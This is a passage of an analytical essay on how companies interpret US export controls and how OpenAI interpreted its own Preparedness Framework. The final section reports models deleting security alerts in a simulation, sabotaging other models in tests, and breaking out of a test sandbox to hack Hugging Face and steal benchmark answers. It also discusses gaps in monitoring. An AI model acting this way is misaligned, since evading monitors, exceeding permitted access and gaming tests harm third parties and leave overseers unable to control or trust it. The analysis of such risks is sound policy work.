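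The bill to grant BIS this power, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House again in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and was waiting in the Senate. One of its Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick, had said that under existing law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models remotely on American-controlled chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing, which could also describe a bill that merely confirms an existing power. McCormick's statement is some evidence against the claim that BIS had the power all along, though one sponsor's statement does not settle what the law already allowed.

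The department had some basis for its reading. BIS had said in 2014 that remote use might involve an export of technology, even if it involved no export of software. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a program and writes code to exploit it gives the user new information, unlike a photo editor, which returns the user's own picture in altered form. If that information is controlled technology, supplying it to a foreigner could be an export under the reasoning of the old opinions. This argument supports controlling certain answers better than it supports controlling every use of the model, including a request to translate a menu. Mayer Brown also noted that the EAR define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify any such item.

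Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, partly reversed the order on 26 June. A second letter allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order had also disrupted talks with American allies. The European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days.

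Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue. A customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers under the statute. Judges rarely rule on an order that is no longer in force, so the government's withdrawal of this one probably left the court with little to decide. If so, the episode produced no judgment on whether access to a model is an export.

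This sequence supports the claim that wording matters less than what officials do. Anthropic had three published BIS opinions and a plausible reading of the statute to rely on, but it needed the government's cooperation and had an hour and a half to act. Even a much clearer definition of "export" might not have changed its immediate response. Although BIS had written the opinions for other companies, Anthropic could have cited them in its defence if the department had tried to punish it for access it had given before 12 June. But they could not protect it from a new requirement.

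The episode counts against one part of the view, that guidance makes rules predictable. A company that had carefully studied BIS's published answers would have predicted the wrong result in June 2026. Agencies also have room to interpret rules, and under pressure an agency can suddenly adopt the broadest reading it can defend, just as a company near a launch date may adopt the narrowest. HSF Kramer warned that company-specific letters make the requirements more volatile. The letters also arrive without the public notice that would let other companies argue about the interpretation first.

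### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers computing power but not access to finished models. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. BIS defines "significant" by a TPP threshold and says that it will consider applications case by case. It describes the requirement as a "logical extension" of the controls on shipping chips to such companies. BIS had restated those controls in guidance in May 2026, as Baker McKenzie noted.

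As in 2025, BIS attached the requirement to the chips and counted a change of use as a transfer. It still did not declare that remote use is an export. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese one, whoever makes that change needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. The important difference from 2025 is that BIS no longer has to show any military purpose, because the location of the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power are normally enough under the new rule.

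The law firm Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had materially narrowed, but not entirely overturned, the exemption in its old opinions. To see the effect, suppose a Norwegian company owns 2,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million, and rents them to a Chinese developer that is training a general-purpose chatbot.

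| Official position | Does the Norwegian company need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Advisory opinion of January 2009 | No, because supplying computing power is not an export |
| Policy statement of May 2025 | Only if it knows of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, on the natural reading |
| Rule of November 2026, for a service that begins afterwards | Yes |
| Rule of November 2026, for a service that was already running | Yes, by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue |

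The last row is the least clear. BIS states that data centres already providing such services must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". It does not say in that passage that continuing without one would violate the EAR. This may be because an existing service involves no new shipment or change of use, so BIS has no recent export or transfer to attach the requirement to. But BIS can make future chips harder to get, which is a serious threat to a data centre that expects to replace its chips every few years. Because the data centre must obtain the licence within 90 days, not just apply for it, meeting the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS works.

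The BIS rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those deployments were lawful, the rule closes a gap, but if some were already illegal, their operators may face penalties as well as future licence requirements, because the government has five years to bring an export case.

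Operators can cite strong evidence that the old rules permitted ordinary remote access. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power was outside the EAR, and Wiley states that before November the controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. But the catch-all controls have always covered some conduct. A provider that knowingly trained a model for Chinese military intelligence in 2024 could not have relied on the 2009 opinion, in which BIS warned that providers were still subject to restrictions on helping weapons projects. After May 2025, providers also had notice that BIS might treat a change of customer as a transfer. The hard cases are those in which a provider knew that its customer was Chinese and was training a powerful model, but did not know of any military use. Treating all such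 services as having always been illegal would punish companies for relying on what BIS had told them.

The rule also creates a new unclear boundary. The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. The same chips can train a recommender and a chatbot on the same day. A Chinese social media company could describe a large cluster as serving its recommender, and the data centre would have to decide how much evidence to demand. Companies will presumably ask BIS for guidance on this too.

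Companies may find that BIS cannot give a confident answer. In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Black's theory assumes that companies talk to the people who decide what a rule means. If the White House or the Treasury now makes those decisions, years of conversation with BIS's licensing officials may do little to help companies predict them.

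### Whether an earlier revision would have worked better

BIS had several opportunities to replace its cloud opinions with a general rule. In May 2011, an official quoted in *Politico Quotes Partner Eric McClafferty on Export Control Challenges* (2011) was sceptical about amending the regulations for the cloud. In 2016, BIS did amend them for companies that store data there. Under the amendment, sending unclassified technology to the cloud is not an export if the sender encrypts it from end to end to an approved standard and does not intentionally store it in certain countries. Latham & Watkins explains that an export happens only when someone gives a foreign person the means to read the technology. The amendment showed that BIS could write a workable rule about the cloud, but BIS left the question of computing power to its letters.

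A rule from 2011 might easily have been a bad one. Few people then foresaw how much rented computing power would matter for AI, and a numerical limit would have aged as badly as the 1990s limits on computer exports. It might also have burdened thousands of harmless online services. October 2022 is a more plausible date for a rule. BIS had just decided that advanced chips were too sensitive to ship to China, so it had reason to ask whether Chinese companies could rent them elsewhere. It could have acted even without authority over remote access, because the November 2026 rule works through shipments and transfers of chips, which BIS already regulated in 2022.

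The licence applications due by February 2027 could show how much the delay mattered. BIS could ask each data centre operator when its service began, how much computing power it supplied and what the customer used it for. If large clusters had been training leading Chinese models since 2023, an earlier rule would have restricted important AI development. If most of the capacity ran shopping recommendations, the gap was less serious than its critics believed. Operators that stop serving Chinese customers will not apply, so BIS would also need their past sales records.

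The effect of refusing customers would also depend on where they go next. Some may switch to Chinese chips, smuggle American ones or divide their work among data centres that each stay under the threshold. If they recover most of their computing power within a few months, the same rule in 2022 would probably have delayed them by about as long. If their new models fall noticeably behind, the years without the rule helped them considerably. Chinese companies had fewer good domestic chips in 2022 than they have now, so a rule then might have slowed them more than a refusal would today.

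BIS's internal papers from 2022 and 2023 would be the best evidence of whether the guidance itself caused the delay. If they show that officials recognised the gap but felt unable to contradict opinions on which a whole industry had built its business, then the certainty that BIS gave cloud companies in 2009 made the later problem harder to fix. But officials may instead have lacked staff, doubted their legal authority or given in to lobbying, in which case BIS might have waited just as long without the opinions.

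## How companies read the same export rules differently

The cloud opinions suited the providers, so comparing several companies that faced the same text at the same time is a better test of how often companies read rules narrowly. If nearly all of them read it narrowly, the likely cause is the wording or a pressure they share, but if only one does, the cause is probably specific to that company. Since 2019, US controls on AI chips and on sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei have allowed several such comparisons.

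### The chipmakers that resumed sales to Huawei

In May 2019, BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to send them almost anything "subject to the EAR". Micron, which makes memory chips, stopped shipping to Huawei, as did other American chipmakers.

IndustryWeek's *US Companies Find Legal Ways Around Trump’s Huawei Blacklist* reported in June that Micron had resumed shipping certain components to Huawei after its lawyers studied the rules, and that Intel had also resumed sales. The lawyers had noticed that the Entity List restricts goods subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), not all sales by American companies. A chip made in an American company's Singapore factory might not be subject to the EAR.

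Two tests determined whether the controls covered a foreign-made product. Under the "de minimis" rule, a product could escape the controls if American content made up less than 25% of it. For example, a $20 memory module from Singapore with $4 of controlled American parts would be 20% American. The second test applied to foreign-made products of American technology. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, explained that the restrictions covered such a product only if both the technology and the product were sensitive enough for national-security controls.

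The chipmakers had strong reasons to look for such an answer. According to KrASIA's *Chipmaker Micron resumes shipments to Huawei after nosedive in quarterly revenue*, Huawei accounted for about 13% of Micron's annual sales, and Micron's quarterly revenue had just fallen 38% from a year earlier. Micron's chief executive repeatedly declined to explain the company's legal analysis.

The narrow reading was probably correct. Wolf agreed with it, and the Semiconductor Industry Association said after talks with the government that companies could clearly supply some items. People familiar with the administration's discussions told IndustryWeek that its national security hawks had misunderstood the rules. The hawks had expected the Entity List to put far more pressure on Huawei than its wording allowed. The chipmakers had withheld some products they were free to sell, though a company that pauses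 sales for a few weeks while its lawyers check the rules has not necessarily adopted a broad reading.

Wolf pointed out that the Commerce Department could easily change which foreign-made goods the rules covered, and in May 2020 it did. The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, and the department extended it to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. In the department's announcement, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross blamed Huawei and its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, for exploiting the rules, and did not mention the American suppliers.

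The May 2020 version still left out standard products that Huawei had not designed, such as ordinary memory chips, and commenters told BIS that Huawei could still buy some that were made abroad. In August, BIS dropped the condition about who had designed the product, closing the opening that the chipmakers had found about fourteen months earlier. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) explains that the earlier version had created "an uneven playing field" for suppliers whose comparable products were already subject to the EAR.

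Micron resumed sales to Huawei, a major customer, when the export rules allowed them, and stopped again in September 2020 when the rules changed. If it had only wanted an excuse to sell, it would have looked for another one.

### Seagate and the stages of making a hard drive

Under the August 2020 rule, a company needed a licence to sell a foreign-made product if it knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction and the product came from a factory that depended on certain American technology. The connection could be quite remote:

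1. An equipment maker uses controlled American technology to produce a machine. The machine is then a "direct product" of that technology, even if the equipment maker builds it outside the United States.
2. A factory abroad installs the machine as a "major component" of the plant.
3. The factory uses the machine to make a product for Huawei. The seller needs a licence for that product, even if it contains no American parts.

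The dispute with Seagate was about the second step. Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to US Technology Abroad* (2020) quotes a note to the rule that defined a major component as equipment "essential to the 'production' of an item, including testing equipment". Someone had asked BIS to define "essential" before it finished the rule, and it answered in the preamble, the official explanation published with the rule. BIS noted that the EAR's definition of production covers all stages, including engineering, assembly, inspection and testing, so equipment of the listed types was essential if a factory used it in any of them.

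Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba were the only companies that could make hard disk drives. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling them to Huawei, while Seagate continued. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*, which sets out the charges, Seagate "incorrectly interpreted" the rule as requiring it to evaluate "only the last stage" of its manufacturing process.

The difference mattered because the machines that BIS identified were used before the last stage of manufacturing. One used lasers to check the discs' surfaces for pits, bumps and particles. Others etched and coated the tiny heads that read and write data. A company that examined only the last stage could ignore all these machines, but on BIS's reading any one of them was enough to trigger the licence requirement.

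Lawyers who wrote about the case found parts of the rule unclear. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Imposes $300M Fine, Largest Penalty Ever, Against Seagate* (2023) called many of the terms in such rules vague and said it could be difficult to identify a "major component of a plant". Arnold & Porter's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty* (2023) observed that the regulations alone did not make clear how far down the production chain the rule reached. But BIS had written that every production stage counted and had specifically mentioned inspection. That leaves little support for looking only at the last stage and arguing that heads and discs are separate items, so a machine essential to making a head is not essential to making a drive.

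Seagate also had growing reasons to doubt its reading of the rules. On 14 September 2020, its chief financial officer told a conference that the company was "still going through the final assessment" but that "I don't see any particular restriction for us". Seagate had thus told investors the likely answer before finishing its analysis, which made it more embarrassing to reach a different one. At the same conference, a competitor said it had stopped selling to Huawei and saw no way to resume without a licence.

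In January 2021, the supplier of the etching and coating machines notified Seagate that some of them came from controlled American technology and that using them in essential production, including inspection and testing, could require a licence. Until then, Seagate might have claimed not to know enough about the origins of its equipment. It continued selling for another eight months. BIS had invited companies with questions about the rule to request an advisory opinion, but its order mentions no request from Seagate.

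Export Compliance Daily reported that in October 2022 Seagate told investors its drives were not subject to the EAR. After the settlement, JD Supra quoted Seagate's statement that it had believed it "complied with all relevant export control laws" when it made the sales. Seagate admitted in the settlement to the conduct that BIS alleged. That admission is consistent with its claim of good faith, since BIS itself described the error as one of interpretation. But by early 2021 Seagate could have kept believing its sales were legal only by paying little attention to the evidence that they were not.

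### Whether Seagate's penalty exceeded its gain

Seagate made 429 illegal transactions between August 2020 and September 2021, involving about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. BIS (2023) imposed a $300 million penalty, its largest ever in a standalone administrative case. It said the penalty was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profits from the sales.

Seagate is paying the penalty in twenty quarterly instalments that end in July 2028. If they carry no interest, they were worth about $260 million at the time of the settlement, at a discount rate of 5% a year. That is considerably more than BIS's estimate of the profit. The estimate may not include everything that Seagate gained from becoming Huawei's only supplier of hard drives, but Seagate also had to pay for an outside audit and carry out two of its own. BIS can activate a suspended five-year ban on Seagate's exports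 if the company misses its payments or audits.

In the expected-penalty model, if the penalty is twice the profit, a company that puts its chance of punishment below 50% still expects to profit from selling. Seagate sold openly, so it had little hope of escaping notice. It had to estimate the chance that BIS would reject its reading of the rules and pursue the case. The maximum legal penalty was twice the value of the transactions, or about $2.2 billion, so even a small chance of the full penalty would have meant a large expected cost.

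Seagate's narrow reading was more profitable because its competitors were cautious. Its drive sales to Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to more than $600 million in 2020, and in December a senior Seagate manager wrote that the company had reduced an American customer's supply "to support China". BIS described Western Digital and Toshiba as staying out of the Huawei market for more than a year, although the view that companies exploit vagueness predicts that competition would have led them to adopt Seagate's reading.

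Companies outside the hard-drive industry also stopped selling to Huawei. The order quotes STMicroelectronics and Micron as saying that they had halted shipments, and Broadcom as saying that it had to suspend sales unless it obtained licences. SK Hynix told investors that it had asked for a licence. BIS chose these examples to show that Seagate was unusual, so they are not a fair sample of Huawei's suppliers. The rule may also have applied more obviously to some of these companies' products than to Seagate's. But the examples show that large companies were willing to give up a valuable customer, at least when the penalties were severe and BIS had explained what the rule meant.

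### The clause that moved

In May 2025, BIS itself put an established licence requirement in doubt by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

The requirement dated from November 2023 and covered advanced chips sold to any company whose headquarters, or whose "ultimate parent company", was in China, Macau or certain other countries. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia. As Baker McKenzie explains, BIS originally put the requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with who receives the goods and how they use them.

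The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the most sensitive of these chips. Since this requirement covered Malaysia, those chips no longer needed a separate clause about Chinese subsidiaries there. BIS therefore moved them to section 742.6, which sets controls by destination, but left less sensitive advanced chips in section 744.23.

Suppose a distributor wanted to sell some of the most sensitive chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in July 2025. The old section no longer covered them. The new section did, but only because of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said it would not enforce. The distributor could conclude that it didn't need a licence, or that BIS had suspended only what the rule added, so the 2023 requirement still applied under the new section.

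| Stage or reading | Most sensitive chips, sold to the Malaysian subsidiary | Less sensitive advanced chips, sold to the same subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of November 2023 | Licence required under section 744.23 | Licence required under section 744.23 |
| AI Diffusion Rule as written | Licence required under section 742.6 | Licence required under section 744.23 |
| After May 2025, on the narrow reading | No requirement that BIS would enforce | Licence required under section 744.23 |
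| After May 2025, on the broader reading | Licence required under section 742.6 | Licence required under section 744.23 |

Under the narrow reading, the distributor would need a licence for the weaker chips but not for the strongest ones. It is hard to believe BIS intended this, especially as it said in the title of its press release that it "Strengthens Chip-Related Export Controls". Still, BIS had not said which parts of section 742.6 it would keep enforcing, and a company could reasonably have found its announcement confusing. This narrow reading was easier to defend than Seagate's, because BIS had answered the question about production stages in the rule's preamble but did not answer this one for a year.

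Some companies asked BIS whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. BIS later said that it had received such questions, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. These companies either doubted the narrow reading or wanted official support before relying on it.

Others may have sold the chips. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* cites a South China Morning Post report that some Chinese AI companies had bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One unnamed source put the total in the hundreds of thousands, but the headline refers to chips and the text to servers, which often contain eight of these chips each. The article also suggests that such purchases could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments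 to Malaysia, although companies from other countries have been building data centres there too. Because the total comes from a single source and its units are unclear, it is not a good basis for estimating how many sellers adopted the narrow reading.

Nvidia's practice would be the most informative, because it is the leading supplier. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that neither Nvidia nor AMD immediately responded to requests for comment when BIS clarified the requirement. If Nvidia applied the 2023 requirement throughout, any chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought without licences must have come through other sellers, and the case is about how distributors and server makers read the rule. If Nvidia sold directly to those subsidiaries without licences, it had adopted the narrow reading itself.

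### How BIS answered the question

If the GAO was right that BIS should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress, section 742.6 had applied all along, so the distributor needed a licence however it read the announcement. But Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the GAO's decision to have little practical effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

BIS answered the question in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. It said that the licence requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy did not cover sales to them (BIS, 2026). It told exporters to "continue to seek" licences, which implied that they already had been. On this reading, companies that had sold to such subsidiaries without a licence had broken a rule that BIS was still enforcing. Crowell & Moring recommended that companies examining their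 past sales consider whether to report themselves.

BIS was more lenient towards companies that already had the chips. It said that "bona fide operators of data centers" that otherwise followed the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that this could include data centres that had received chips without a valid licence. The EAR usually restrict what people may do with goods they know were exported illegally, and Baker McKenzie thought BIS seemed to be relaxing that restriction here.

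BIS did not say who counts as a bona fide operator. The phrase might mean a real data-centre business rather than a front company, or it might mean a business that had acted in good faith. A Malaysian subsidiary that bought chips openly on a lawyer's advice would probably qualify under either meaning. One that ran a real data centre but had avoided asking whether it needed a licence might qualify only under the first. BIS's tolerance also didn't clearly protect the seller, so a distributor could still face a penalty for selling chips that its customer was free to use.

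The guidance also left open whether a company could have more than one "ultimate parent company", a question lawyers had been asking since 2023. If a Chinese group and a Malaysian group each own half of a data-centre business, the licence requirement may depend on the answer. Baker McKenzie noted that BIS had arguably prolonged the debate by writing "ultimate parent companies" in one passage. By 17 June, BIS had also had to confirm, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the guidance covered products containing the most sensitive chips as well as the chips themselves.

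### Misreading a rule and hiding a sale

A company that reads a rule narrowly can disclose everything it did and still argue that it acted legally. Seagate did roughly this when it told investors that it would keep selling to Huawei. A smuggler usually knows what the rule requires and depends on officials not finding out where the goods went. Counting smuggling as narrow reading would overstate how inclined companies are to stretch the meaning of rules, and would wrongly suggest that clearer wording could prevent smuggling.

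Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought chips from Nvidia, belongs with the smuggling cases if the allegations against it are true. US authorities allege that it diverted advanced chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November 2026, but the investigations are continuing and the company says it complies with US export controls.

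### The readings that leave no record

Enforcement records make narrow readings of the rules look more common than they are. BIS penalised Seagate for selling, but it had no reason to open a case against Western Digital, which had stopped selling.

Suppose 100 suppliers face an unclear rule. Seventy stop selling, 20 keep selling under a narrow reading that is correct, and 10 keep selling under one that BIS would reject. If BIS finds and penalises three of those 10, its published cases will contain three narrow readings and no cautious ones. Those cases would look the same if 97 suppliers had stopped and BIS had caught all three that continued. Nobody could tell from the penalties whether 30% of suppliers had read the rule narrowly or only 3%.

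The records also leave out narrow readings that BIS accepts or never discovers. The public learned about Micron's reading in 2019 partly because Micron is a listed company whose investors wanted to know about its largest customers. A private distributor could have reached the same conclusion without telling anyone. Penalty records therefore overstate the share of narrow readings that are wrong, but they may also miss many wrong readings.

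The hard-drive case avoids part of this problem because it covers all three companies in the industry. One of them, Seagate, read the rule narrowly and was wrong. But the case became famous because the three companies disagreed. If Seagate had stopped selling too, there would have been no order and probably no reason to study hard drives. An estimate for other industries would have to include those where every company stopped selling and those where every company continued.

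BIS has some of the missing evidence in its licensing files. After the August 2020 rule, a supplier that thought it needed a licence could apply for one, as SK Hynix did. BIS returns applications for exports that don't need a licence, so counting those returns would show how often companies had read the rule too broadly. Requests for advisory opinions, many of which BIS doesn't publish, would show which companies were unsure enough to ask.

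A researcher could find the companies that stopped selling to Huawei without applying for a licence by comparing each supplier's sales to Huawei in the months before and after 17 August 2020. A sudden drop to zero would suggest that the supplier thought the rule covered its sales, unless Huawei had stopped ordering. Where sales continued, the researcher would also need a list of the equipment in the supplier's factories, because a factory with none of the listed machines could legally keep supplying Huawei.

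Random audits of companies would be the best way to find narrow readings that nobody has reported. BIS could ask each company for its written analysis of a particular clause, with the date and the alternatives it considered. This would show BIS careful readings as well as careless ones, and let it check whether companies usually chose the reading that was cheaper to follow when two were plausible. Companies would be more candid if BIS promised not to use their answers to punish good-faith mistakes, though it might then have to overlook some real violations.

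To find out how companies read the rules during the confusion of 2025 and 2026, BIS could start with those that had applied for licences to sell the most sensitive chips to Chinese-owned subsidiaries before the announcement of 13 May 2025. Any that kept applying afterwards had kept to the broader reading, even though BIS had given them a plausible excuse to abandon it. Any that stopped applying but kept selling had adopted the narrow reading. A company that stopped both would have the same record of applications as one that kept selling, so BIS would also need its sales records and any orders it had refused.

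## How AI developers have read their own safety commitments

An AI developer interpreting its own safety framework should have less room for honest error than an exporter interpreting BIS rules, because the developer only has to remember what it meant. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, however, OpenAI said that its framework's wording had failed to express what the company meant, and nobody outside the company could check whether that was true.

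### The clause that OpenAI called ambiguous

In the safeguards column of the Preparedness Framework's main table, OpenAI calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI does not mention autonomy there. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is in the risks column, where it introduces the risk that a model might get around the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it.

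On the broad reading, OpenAI must apply everything in the safeguards column as soon as a model reaches High. On the narrow reading, each safeguard addresses a particular risk, so OpenAI must apply this safeguard only if the model also has the autonomy that the risk depends on.

Other parts of the framework support the narrow reading. The column is headed "safeguard guidelines". OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards starts by identifying plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned deployment, and a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to escape its monitors. A second table deals with long-range autonomy directly, and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. That provision would add little for cybersecurity if High capability alone already required the safeguards, but it would still matter for biology, because the biology row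 has no misalignment item.

A third table lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI could use to show that it has adequate safeguards against a misaligned model. This is awkward for OpenAI because the claim would be pointless if only autonomous models needed those safeguards.

This third table also suggests that the readings differ mainly in what OpenAI had to prove. On the broad reading, OpenAI could still have relied on GPT-5.3-Codex's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to argue this in a Safeguards Report, describe the remaining risk and persuade its Safety Advisory Group that the argument was enough. On the narrow reading, it had to write a report only if it found that the model was autonomous.

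The Midas Project argued for the broad reading. According to Nolan, it also responded to the narrow reading, saying that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy because the company's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

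OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also pointed to a note in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the wording could suggest High cyber capability was enough to require the disputed safeguard, and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. OpenAI published that note with the release, so it shows how the company will read the clause from now on but is weak evidence of what the drafters meant ten months earlier. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", with no exception for the disputed one.

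The broad reading is more natural, mainly because the safeguard is stated without a condition. The narrow reading is defensible as an account of the safeguard's purpose, but OpenAI's claim to it would be stronger if the company had announced that reading before it had a model to release.

### How OpenAI judged the model's autonomy

OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy requires a model to be able to do enough on its own for something like a cyberattack, including deceiving people where the plan needs it. One of the tests OpenAI used as a substitute for measuring this autonomy was Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% on the second version, compared with 64% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI had not set a score that would count as autonomous, so neither result could show whether a model met the definition.

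The system card contains other evidence on the same question, most of it in the chapter on cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours.

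But GPT-5.3-Codex failed the hardest scenarios for evading defences. It also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. A reasonable person could therefore have concluded that the model could not yet run a whole operation alone, though it would have been harder to say that OpenAI had ruled out that ability.

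Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than human specialists at sabotaging other AI models in short exercises where the testers told it to, although it seldom acted deceptively. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

The safeguards OpenAI had ready help explain why it treated its two doubts differently. Those against malicious users, the product of what it called a "months-long" effort, were in place at launch, but the internal ones were not. Although OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of its coding models for five months, the monitors reviewed activity only afterwards and so could not prevent harm. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If it had also resolved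 its doubt about autonomy cautiously, it would probably have had to restrict its own engineers' use of the model until it had built better safeguards.

### What happened to the clause after February

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) states that the models reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI could no longer claim its models lacked autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

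OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not applied it to every run in which a model could use tools. This exposes another unclear word in the disputed clause, "deployment". A company could argue that testing a model is not deployment, in which case even the broad reading might not have required safeguards for the test that went wrong.

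The hack also started an argument about the framework's higher threshold, Critical, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the Hugging Face attack, but accepted that OpenAI might dispute whether the flaws were severe enough. That objection applies only to the first test. To rule out the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the attack was not new, the target was not well defended or the models had more than a general goal.

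OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models had reached Critical. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. That statement did not cover the unreleased model, the stronger of the two.

OpenAI has also changed the documents around the clause. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that now serves as its framework under California law. The second of its three tiers for cyberattacks repeats the old definition of High almost word for word but lists no safeguards. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards in a general section. It still uses the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as covering practices beyond current legal requirements. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version.

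OpenAI's practice has moved towards the broad reading. Since August it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests by models at least as capable as Sol, with no separate finding of autonomy needed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of every advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI may have concluded that what its critics wanted was prudent without accepting that it had promised to do it.

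California officials have not publicly resolved the February complaint. The attorney general's office declined at the time to confirm or deny that it was investigating. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) linked the suit to the Hugging Face attack.

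### "Experimental", "frontier" and other disputed words

Several earlier disputes were about whether a developer's promises covered a particular release. In 2023, Google and other companies told the White House they would publish safety reports on all "significant" public releases of new models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card, which reports a model's tests and limitations. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Within days of the release, anyone with a free Gemini account could use the model.

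Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release and more detail later, so the remaining dispute is about timing. The White House commitment depended on whether the public could use the model, and calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the number of people who can misuse it. A trial does differ from a finished product, and a few hundred testers using a model for a week would probably not be a significant public release.

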